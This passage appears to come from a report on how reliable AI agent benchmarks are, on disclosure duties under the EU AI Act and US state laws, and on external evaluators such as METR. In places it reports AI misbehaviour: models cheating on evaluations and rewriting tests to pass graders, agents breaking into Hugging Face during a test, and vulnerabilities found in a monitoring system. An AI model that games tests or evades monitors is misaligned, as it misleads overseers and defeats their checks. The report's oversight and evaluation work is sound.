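Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used 22 benchmarks to estimate how reliable rankings are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that chance and the choice of test conditions don't affect the ranking. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of specific pairs of model and harness, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves. A leaderboard that ranks the agents it tested very reliably can therefore still be a poor way to rank the models they use.

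A fixed harness can also change over time. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, its harness had a significant upgrade in February 2026, so a difference between scores from before and after that date may come from the upgrade.

### Each developer's best harness

Customers buy the model and the harness together, so one can argue that evaluators should test them together. Someone choosing between Codex and Claude Code to repair the calendar library has no use for either model's score in a harness that neither company sells. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it recommends evaluations with the settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI benefits because those settings raise its scores, but the advice is still sensible for anyone who will use those products. Testing a model at its best also matters for safety, because a poor harness can hide a dangerous capability.

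Zhang and colleagues reply that deploying models and comparing them have different purposes. A customer rightly benefits from a better harness, but a score that people read as a ranking of models should isolate the model's contribution. This seems right, so the customer's argument supports ranking products but not crediting the model with the whole result. It also doesn't help a company that wants to put a model into its own harness, as HubSpot does with Breeze.

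Disclosure also matters because customers who buy a model and harness together need to know that the harness in the test is the one they will get. Otherwise, a developer could build one harness for the benchmark and sell another. Epoch AI warns that customising a harness for each model risks tuning the harness to the test. In extreme cases, the harness can contain the answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that an official harness for a customer-service benchmark included examples from the test, and they discarded the results produced with it.

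### A grid of models and harnesses

Zhang and colleagues used a grid design, testing every model in several harnesses. Only this design can show whether a high score comes from the model, the harness or a good match between them. The researchers recommend testing at least two models in two harnesses, with everything else held constant.

The best argument for a grid is that more tasks can't replace it. Let M be the variance of the lasting differences between models, I the variance of the interaction and h the number of harnesses. With an unlimited number of tasks, the formula of Hardy and colleagues becomes

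Reliability = M / (M + I/h)

If M and I are equal, the reliability can't exceed 0.5 with one harness, however many tasks the evaluator adds. The limit rises to 0.67 with two harnesses and 0.8 with four. In their data, unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. An evaluator who has already run several hundred tasks in one harness may learn more from running some of them in another.

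The main objection is cost, which varies widely. The final runs in Zhang and colleagues' grid cost about $216 in total, or 12 cents per attempt. ARC Prize's runs in the table above cost about $358,500 for a single model. Shi and colleagues spent over $300,000 on computing. A full grid is affordable for short coding tasks, but few independent evaluators could pay for one on ARC-AGI-3.

A grid's results also depend on what is in it. *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports a grid of ten models, seven harnesses and 274 tasks. One model-harness pair scored 4.62 points above what the averages predicted, but removing a different model from the grid cut this gap to 1.92. Results from small grids are less reliable. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that GPT-4o's score fell from 0.667 to 0.400 when only the harness changed, but there were only 15 tasks, each attempted once,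 so the drop was a difference of four tasks.

A practical compromise is to run each model twice, once in a shared harness and once in its developer's own. Shi and colleagues did this, and ARC Prize now plans to report both kinds of result. The shared harness allows a fair but limited comparison of models, while the developer's harness shows what its customers can expect. The cost rises only in proportion to the number of models. This design can't show whether Codex is a good harness in general or merely suits OpenAI's models, because it doesn't test Claude in Codex, but most leaderboard readers don't need to know that.

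### The minimum a score report should state

Evaluators can't publish a grid with every score, but they can all describe how they obtained it. A report should state at least:

- the exact model and reasoning setting, and the host and programming interface through which the evaluator used it;
- the name and version of the harness, with its code or a completed Harness Card, and whether it kept the model's reasoning between steps;
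- who built the harness, and whether they adjusted it using this benchmark;
- the number of tasks, any tasks left out, the number of attempts at each, and how these became one score;
- the limits on time, steps and spending, and the actual cost;
- the margin of error, and the share of attempts that ended without an answer;
- the rule for scoring attempts that cheated, and any known overlap with the training data;
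- whether each rival's score in the same chart comes from the same harness.

Some of these seemingly minor details have large effects. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on one benchmark between its own programming interface and a standard one. The number of tasks also matters because evaluators sometimes can't run all of them. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models, and Epoch AI uses 484.

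An evaluator can also show that its setup works by reproducing a known result. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.4 in Codex and documented the hardware it used. This check is useful because a broken harness and a weak model can produce the same low score.

In *Terminal Agents*, a survey of command-line agents, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) would also like evaluators to publish replayable traces. This is more than a minimum, but it would let readers see whether an agent failed because of a wrong answer or a rejected tool call.

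One sentence would have prevented the misleading comparison between Astra and Sol: "GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games in the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of $18,817; in the Standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7%, and Sol scored 7.8%."

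## What the law requires, and who receives it

Most of the disclosures described so far were voluntary. Since August 2025 the European Union has required some of them from companies that offer a general-purpose model there, and several American states have passed laws of their own. These laws entitle different recipients to different facts. For example, OpenAI must tell the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for such models, how many parameters GPT-6 Astra has if the office asks. A company that builds a product on Astra should get at least a range, but the public isn't entitled to either.

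| Law | Recipient | Applies from | Architecture | Training data | Reward setup | Runtime configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, public summary | Public | August 2025 | Modalities and parent models | Sources, some in detail | Some human and AI feedback | Nothing mandatory |
| EU AI Act, Annex XII | Companies building on the model | August 2025 | General | General | No item | How the model connects to other software |
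| EU AI Act, Annex XI | AI Office and national authorities, on request | August 2025 | General, plus size | General | General | How software components fit together (riskiest models only) |
| California AB 2013 | Public | January 2026 | No item | General, on twelve topics | No item | No item |
| California SB 53 | Public and state emergency office | January 2026 | Output modalities | No item | No item | Safeguards and internal use, in general terms |
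| New York RAISE Act | Public and state regulator | January 2027 | Much as SB 53 | Much as SB 53 | Much as SB 53 | Much as SB 53 |

Illinois' SB 315 is ungraded, because grading it requires its final text and exact status.

### The public

The summary of training content is the only part of the AI Act's model documentation that everyone can read. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a developer to publish it on its own website and wherever it distributes the model, by the day the model goes on the EU market. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open models aren't exempt, so DeepSeek needs a summary for V4 Pro even though anyone can download the model.

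The required detail depends on where the data came from. A developer has to name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used for a given modality. For pages it crawled itself, it has to list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content they supplied. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. For licensed data, a developer has to disclose only that it has licences and which modalities they cover. It never has to give the proportions of the mix. The Commission chose these levels of detail to protect trade secrets, and assumed that rights holders who signed a licence already know about it.

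The template also covers part of the reward setup. Its section on synthetic data includes distillation and "AI feedback through reinforcement learning", and the developer must name any model on the market that it used for these purposes. If a model judge scored attempts at the calendar bug during training, that judge arguably belongs in the public summary. DeepSeek's specialist teachers for V4 Pro belong there too, at least in a general description. A reader could learn which model did the grading, but not its instructions or what the test suites checked. Another section covers human-generated data from reinforcement learning.

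The template covers almost nothing about the runtime. The Commission decided that the summary doesn't have to include material a model reads while in use, such as documents it retrieves, unless the model learns from it.

California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022 and offered to Californians. Developers must give a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it first used them. The twelve topics include some that the European template leaves out, but California has no equivalent of the 3% and 10% rules, so a developer can address all twelve in general terms. Neither law requires developers to disclose train-test overlap.

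xAI challenged AB 2013 in court in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give up trade secrets and would compel speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

California's other law, SB 53, concerns catastrophic risk. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that covers its intended uses, output modalities, risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The report does not have to describe the training data or the graders. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days.

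The threshold in SB 53 depends on training compute, which developers rarely publish. V4 Pro's pre-training took roughly a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations that the law sets as its threshold, so DeepSeek is almost certainly below it. OpenAI's public summary doesn't give enough information to make the same calculation for Astra, and the invented figures used earlier to illustrate the uncertainty fall on both sides of the threshold.

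### Companies that build on a model

HubSpot, which builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models, has a right to more information about those models than the public does. Annex XII to the AI Act lists the minimum that a model's developer must give such a company. The list includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, its maximum input size, the type and provenance of its training data, and how it can interact with software "that is not part of the model itself". The developer must provide this information without being asked.

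The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can sign to show compliance with the Act. Its *Model Documentation Form* lists the information these duties require and marks who may see each answer.

| Item | Detail required | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | "A general description of the model architecture, e.g. a transformer architecture" (about 20 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
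| Design of the model | "key design specifications of the model, including rationale and assumptions made" (about 100 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact size | Parameters, to two significant figures | Yes | No | No |
| Approximate size | One of eight ranges, the highest being over 1 trillion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training process | Main stages, design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for" (about 400 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
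| Reasons for decisions | How and why the developer made key choices in training (about 200 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kinds of data source | Tick boxes such as web crawling and user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of data | Size of the training, testing and validation data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the AI Office would receive the figure of 1.6 trillion parameters, while a company building on the model would receive only "over 1 trillion". That range is arguably less than Annex XII requires, since the annex lists the number of parameters itself. The form doesn't have a separate item for active parameters or for numerical precision. (DeepSeek has published both, so the limits matter more for closed models.)

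The restriction on disclosing the training process is more serious. HubSpot decides whether a Breeze agent can edit files without approval, and knowing whether the model learned from graders it could fool would help HubSpot decide. But the form reserves "what the model is designed to optimise for" for regulators. OpenAI could still share this information voluntarily or under a contract, and a large customer may have the bargaining power to insist on it.

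### Regulators and auditors

Regulators receive the most information, but only on request. The request must come from the AI Office, which can also act for a national authority, and must state its legal basis and purpose. It can cover only the items strictly necessary for the task, and the answers stay confidential.

Even a full answer may not be enough to judge a reward setup. The form's example for the training process describes a model that first learns to predict the next word and is then "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs", with no mention of a task, an environment or a grader. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with more than ten specialist teachers, so if it divided the recommended 400 words equally among them, each would get fewer than 40. The recommended length isn't a legal limit, and the AI Act lets the AI Office request further information, but an official would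 need to know what to ask for. The form also requires the sizes of the training and testing data, but not the overlap between them.

Free and open-source models are exempt from providing the documentation for regulators and builders unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. V4 Pro's pre-training took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% below that threshold. This estimate is a lower bound, so the full total is probably above the threshold. Whether DeepSeek must describe its rewards to the AI Office could depend on which stages of training the regulators count.

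Developers of systemic-risk models must also document their evaluations and, where applicable, the system architecture, including how software components "build or feed into each other". This is the closest the Act's rules for general-purpose models come to covering a harness. Under the Code, the duty is limited to what the developer knows about how its model has been integrated into AI systems. OpenAI, for example, knows much more about Codex than about a particular customer's Breeze agent.

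SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their own models, which product documentation usually omits. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use. The state also receives reports of critical safety incidents, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 hurt nobody, so it is debatable whether SB 53 required a report.

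Auditors have much weaker rights. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require an outside audit. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI did agree to an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, whereas a violation of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. The accord also gives the public no right to read the auditor's findings.

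The American government's review of Astra before its release was voluntary too. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that the framework for such reviews explicitly excludes any power to approve a model in advance. The European Commission has the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market. American and European regulators may therefore have no binding right to information about a model until customers have started using it.

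### GPT-6 Astra's summary, field by field

OpenAI's summary for Astra is dated 2 September 2026, a day before OpenAI put the model on the EU market, so it met the deadline. The table compares OpenAI's answers with a strict reading of the template.

| Section | What the template requires | What OpenAI provided | As required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Provider | Name and contact details | OpenAI Ireland, with its address | Yes |
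| 1.2 Model | Exact versions covered, market date, links to other documentation | Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle"; a date; no links | Partly |
| 1.3 Size | A range for each modality | The top range for text, images, audio and video | Yes |
| 1.3 Latest data | Month and year, and whether training continues on new data | A date for "some data" | Partly |
| 1.3 Languages | Languages covered, especially official EU ones | English, and no other language by name | Partly |
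| 2.1 Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset | Text from Common Crawl, without a link or version | Partly |
| 2.2.1 Licensed data | Yes or no, and modalities | "Other", with all four modalities ticked | No |
| 2.2.2 Other private data | Modalities, nature of the content, languages | All four modalities, from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" | Partly |
| 2.3 Crawlers | Name, purpose, behaviour and dates | All four for GPTBot | Yes |
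| 2.3 Domain names | The top 10% by amount of content | Categories such as "region-specific portals" | No |
| 2.4 User data | General description of the products it came from | ChatGPT and Codex as examples of products it "may" use | Partly |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Models on the market, with links to their summaries; information about others | Three GPT models without links; others by purpose | Partly |
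| 2.6 Other data | Narrative description | Examples written by vendors and professionals | Yes |
| 3.1 Opt-outs | Measures and protocols | Compliance with robots.txt | Yes |
| 3.2 Illegal content | Description of measures taken | Measures that "may include" four kinds of filter | Partly |

Five of the 15 answers provide everything the template requires, eight provide part of it and two provide none of it. Someone else could reasonably move an answer or two between the first two groups, because terms like "general description" are very open to interpretation.

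The missing domain names are the clearest failure, because the instruction in this field is to list names, with "example.com" as the format and a downloadable file as a suggested attachment. OpenAI has a possible defence, since the Commission's notice twice describes the field as a summary in "narrative form". But a list of categories doesn't let website owners find out whether OpenAI used their site. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request about domains outside the top 10%, but this is voluntary and was supposed to supplement the list.

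For licensed data, the template has only two boxes, yes and no. OpenAI added a third, ticked it, and explained that its partnerships "may include" access to non-public content. The reader can't tell from this whether OpenAI has any commercial licences for training data, though the wording might accurately describe complicated contracts.

In its answer on public datasets, OpenAI ticked text, images, video and audio but named a large dataset only for text. If no public image dataset exceeded 3% of the public image data, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them, because 33 datasets at 3% each add up to only 99%. The same is true of audio and video. Either OpenAI used that many, which is plausible, or it left out at least one dataset it was required to name. Readers can't tell which from the summary.

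OpenAI also said the summary applies to all future releases of Astra. The Commission allows one summary to cover several versions if its content would be identical for each, and requires an update when a developer trains a model further on data that change the summary. OpenAI can't know in September whether a version it hasn't trained yet will need a different summary, so its statement is safest to read as a plan.

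### Compliance since August 2025

Developers were slow to comply. In December 2025, four months after the duty began, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summary for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3 series. OpenAI and Google had put very brief descriptions of the data in their model cards instead. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked as the first version and dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office could start enforcing the rules. OpenAI had discussed GPT-5.2 in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, so if the model was on the EU market by then, the summary was at least five months late.

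The start of enforcement seems to have led to more published summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues found only four in January 2026, plus a similar document from Microsoft. AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by 7 August, and its tracker now lists 80. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer on the list, but DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have since joined it. Part of the increase may come from better searching, because the lab reports that summaries are very hard to find. OpenAI links to its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

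The number of summaries rose much more than their quality. The lab has graded 64 of the 80 summaries, and 46 of those got a C or C+ for transparency. Only 15 got a B or better, most of them from small or publicly funded developers such as the Swiss AI Initiative and the French company Pleias. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI has scored above C+.

Blankvoort and colleagues score each summary on up to 242 metrics. They give full, half or no credit on each metric and weight the most important questions more heavily. They treat the template's optional fields as mandatory, to reward developers who volunteer more, so a company could lose marks without breaking the law. One person scored each of the first five documents and a second checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but someone checking existing scores is more likely to agree with them than someone scoring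 independently. The same caveat applies to the AI Agent Index.

The method can also be generous, because it grades companies on how well they answer the Commission's questions, some of which are easy. Bria, which makes image models, got 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness. It trains only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little, and questions that don't apply to a company don't lower its score. Bria could therefore do well without naming a licensor.

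The lab also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which it has found none. Fourteen are Google's, four are IBM's and two are Writer's. IBM and Writer were the top two companies in the 2025 transparency index, but the lab lists no summary from either, so companies that disclose a lot evidently don't always publish these summaries. The list is preliminary, though, and may include models whose summaries aren't yet due. For example, Writer released Palmyra X5 in April 2025, so it probably has until August 2027 to publish one.

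GPT-5.6 Sol, for which METR got three different time horizons because the model cheated, is also on the list. OpenAI published a summary for a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna. One summary might legally be enough for both models if they share a base and their data hardly differ, but the lab couldn't establish whether they do. Gemini 4 Argon and Olmo 3 are on neither list.

Signing the Code may not lead companies to disclose much more. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies in their 2025 index, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies, which are a small part of the documentation form. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which doesn't commit it to disclosing anything on the form, but it still has to meet the Act's own requirements.

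The AI Office can order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It doesn't check whether a developer used any particular work. AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the office is investigating compliance with the summary requirement. We have found no fine or published information request about a summary.

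### Rewards and runtime between the laws

The laws cover reward setups, but in little detail. In Europe, the public can learn about some of the feedback used in training, and regulators can ask what the model was optimised for. A developer could satisfy both requirements without disclosing how often the model cheated, which tricks its graders missed or whether it could edit the tests. Adding these three questions to the form would be more useful than raising the recommended word count.

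Runtime configurations are harder to fit into laws about models. NIST, the US standards agency, had the same difficulty with a voluntary standard. Its *Extended Outline* (2025) covers documentation of datasets and models but leaves out whole systems, despite substantial interest in them, because they would raise many more considerations, such as how models interact and the different goals systems serve.

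The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. These rules require documentation of the whole system, including human oversight and logging, and the first of them will now apply from December 2027. Whether the rules cover a system depends on what it is used for rather than how autonomous it is, so an agent that ranks job applicants would be covered, while one that repairs a calendar library normally wouldn't.

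For that calendar agent, OpenAI would have to give HubSpot the technical information it needs to connect the model. HubSpot would know the harness, and its customer would know which actions need approval. None of the European rules for general-purpose models requires them to combine this information in one description of the agent. If the agent rewrote the tests with approval switched off, an investigator would have to collect the model's documentation, the harness settings and the customer's permissions from three companies.

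## Reasons to withhold, and ways to check a claim

Developers can keep secret whatever the law doesn't require them to disclose, and most give reasons for doing so. OpenAI gave the best-known ones in March 2023, when its *GPT-4 Technical Report* withheld the model's size, data and training method because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason and that safety would matter more as models became more capable. Developers also withhold information because they fear copyright suits, though they rarely admit it. People who build tests also have a good reason to keep them private.

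### What each argument protects

The competitive argument is that a company should keep its research results secret to recover what it spent on them. Finding out which designs, data and training methods work takes years and a lot of money. A rival who can read the results gets them almost for free and can undercut the company that paid for them. Sutskever argued along these lines about GPT-4, which he said had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to build. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company can't share publicly because they are commercially sensitive.

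Competition is a strong reason to protect recipes, such as the layer design, the data mix proportions, the training environments and the weights in a reward formula. It is a much weaker reason to withhold facts about how training turned out. If Anthropic disclosed that Opus 5.5 had rewritten the tests in 2% of its coding attempts during training (an invented figure), a rival couldn't use that number to build anything. The harness is a borderline case because a good one can add ten points to a benchmark score, but OpenAI and Google have released the code for theirs anyway.

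Sutskever's safety argument was that if a model can do great harm, and a detailed description would help others build one like it, the description should stay private. Both this argument and the competitive one justify withholding the architecture and training methods, so outsiders can't easily tell which of the two a company is acting on.

Anthropic's version of the argument is broader: some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors if published. This argument applies mainly to the runtime, especially classifiers and monitors. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing the details of a vulnerability before OpenAI fixes it would be foolish, but most of the reason for secrecy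 is gone once it is fixed.

The copyright argument is harder to quote, because a developer that made it in public would be helping potential plaintiffs. The argument is roughly that a prudent company names as few sources as possible, because courts haven't settled when training on copyrighted work is lawful and damages can be enormous. An author who sues must show that the developer copied their work, and a list of sources could show this. Sutskever gave The Verge a different reason, that "training data is technology", and did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material.

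Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. The case concerned roughly 500,000 books from pirate libraries, so Anthropic paid about $3,000 a book. American law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or $75 billion for that many books. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, so the settlement mainly reflected how Anthropic had obtained the books.

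The argument about legal risk covers only where the training data came from and how the developer acquired it. It gives no reason to hide the mix of languages or the overlap with a benchmark. It is also a poor justification, because companies that broke the law can use it as easily as companies that didn't, although even a company with a lawful dataset can reasonably fear the cost of defending it in court. Lawsuits over other issues may discourage other disclosures. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". Company lawyers who read this may hesitate to approve a frank account of an agent's misconduct.

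Concern about gaming comes mainly from evaluators. A test measures ability only if the model hasn't been trained on it, and published tests end up in training data, as those in SWE-bench Verified did. A test that must stay useful over time should therefore be kept private. Some evaluators now hide their tests even from the company whose model they are testing. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, an auditing organisation led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

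In a developer's own training, this argument supports withholding the exact tests and rubrics in the reward setup. A rival could train on them, and they could end up in the pre-training data for the developer's next model. But the developer could disclose what share of the tasks a model judge graded, what the judge read and how often people disagreed with it. It could also publish tests once it has stopped using them.

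### The replies, and whether they hold at the frontier

Companies under similar pressures disclose very different amounts, and Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to the companies' priorities. IBM is a counterexample to all four arguments for withholding, since it satisfied six indicators in the transparency index that no other company did. DeepSeek published the formula for R1's rewards and the design of V4's layers.

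These replies are weaker for the most capable models. IBM and the next two companies in the index, Writer and AI21 Labs, focus on business customers, and none of the three has to protect a model that competes with Astra or Opus 5.5.

DeepSeek's openness is evidence both for and against withholding details for competitive reasons. DeepSeek has published a great deal and remained competitive, but other laboratories now train with its GRPO algorithm, so competitors do copy what they can read. A company that trails the leaders probably also loses less from being copied and gains more from the attention. Even DeepSeek says almost nothing about where its data came from.

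Companies differ less when their stakes are similar. Five of the 13 companies in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Their scores run from 31 to 46, less than a fifth of the full range. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. This is plausible, but it explains the scores by shared incentives, which fits poorly with their view that priorities matter most.

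OpenAI may well have a lot to lose by publishing Astra's architecture or training recipe. But a more capable model also gives outsiders more reason to want the facts, and none of the four arguments for withholding covers everything that leading developers withhold. A developer could publish the share of a benchmark that was in the training data, or the share of training attempts in which the model edited the tests, without revealing the model's design, a data source or a test question. Either figure could embarrass the company, which is a motive for withholding it that developers don't officially give.

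### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

A detailed disclosure can still be false or misleading. The transparency index records whether a company made a specific enough statement, but its scorers don't investigate whether the statement is correct. Stanford CRFM quotes Anthropic as saying that its web crawler follows websites' robots.txt files and that the company conducts "diligence" on its training data. A website owner can check the first claim against the site's own server logs, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the second without the company's help.

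Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 shows how a true statement can mislead. Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The score put it in second place, but it belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, which was different from the version people could download. Meta's announcement did call the tested model experimental, though many readers missed this. LMArena tested the downloadable version a few days later, and it ranked 32nd.

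Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one also happened to do well on LMArena. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained on test sets, and blamed the model's uneven quality on software that was not yet stable. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please voters. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit".

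*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena let some companies test many private variants of their models and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data, which companies can use to train models to score better on it. LMArena replied that the leaderboard isn't unfair just because one company chooses to submit more models than another.

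Private testing can inflate a score even if every vote is honest. Suppose the 27 variants are equally good, and chance gives each score a standard error of 10 points. The best of the 27 will then score about 20 points too high on average, enough to predict a 53% win rate against an equally good model. If a company published only that score, the result would be real, but readers would need to know about the other 26 to interpret it. In practice, voters do prefer some variants to others, so the best score also reflects a real difference. The gain from that difference is fair if the company then releases that variant, which Meta did not.

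### Ways to check a claim

Outsiders could compare the two versions of Maverick because Meta had released the parameters of one. If Llama 4 had been closed, they would have had to rely on Meta to provide the same version everywhere. Other ways of checking a claim cover different things and require the public to trust different people.

| Method | What it can verify | Main cost | Whom the public must trust |
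|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing artefacts | Any object that the developer releases in full | The secret, permanently | The developer, on whether the release matches what it trained or sells |
| Reproducing results | Runtime configuration | From cents per attempt to hundreds of thousands of dollars per model | Whoever reran the test |
| Confidential review | Whatever the developer shows the reviewer | Expert time on both sides | The reviewer, and the developer's choice of evidence |
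| Embedded evaluators | Potentially all four objects | Months of expert time, and a risk of leaks | The evaluator, and the terms of the agreement |

Releasing artefacts requires the least trust, but it still requires some. Anyone can search Olmo 3's data for the fix to the calendar library, but the search covers only what Ai2 released. To prove that Ai2 trained on exactly those data, someone would have to repeat the training. If a company sells access to a model on its own servers, releasing the parameters doesn't prove that customers get the same ones.

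Reproducing a result checks the developer's description of the runtime as well as the score. When the Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.4 in Codex, it also gained good evidence that OpenAI had described the set-up accurately, because a wrong description would probably have led to a different score. But reproduction reveals very little about the training data, because a model that has memorised the answers will score just as well the second time.

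Confidential review suits facts that are sensitive but easy to summarise. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key staff (METR, 2025). For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up the Codex harness, so it could examine two things that customers may never see. METR disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it before publication.

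Such a review can improve what the public reads. METR published two versions of its review of a section in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report as the second version described. The public still couldn't see all the evidence, since the report relied substantially on internal evaluations, internal monitoring and a survey about model use within the company, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

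A reviewer who sees only selected documents also has trouble confirming that something never happened. Anthropic could show METR a thousand training environments in which the model can't edit the tests, and METR still wouldn't know whether the model can edit them in the others. Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem by working inside the company and looking for evidence themselves.

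### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations that followed, who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

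Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the team's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR can question the redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

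News reports differ on whether METR can see the architecture. NDTV describes it as off limits, along with customer data and legally privileged information. An earlier version of the same agency report, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic can redact. If NDTV is right, METR can't confirm a claim about parameter count. If CNA is right, METR might see the number but be unable to publish it.

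Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. Those in the lowest of its three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, even if Faculty does excellent work.

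On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report. These continue its earlier series of reviews, so they may not have resulted from the embedded access.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says it will give these organisations some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs.

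METR's task is the most relevant to reward setups. It will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with access to checkpoints, recorded attempts and the records of OpenAI's monitors. Within the agreed limits, METR decides what to look for. This matters for the statistics. Suppose METR reads 3,000 attempts chosen at random and finds no cheating. If it doesn't miss any, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, because at that rate the chance of 3,000 clean attempts in a row is

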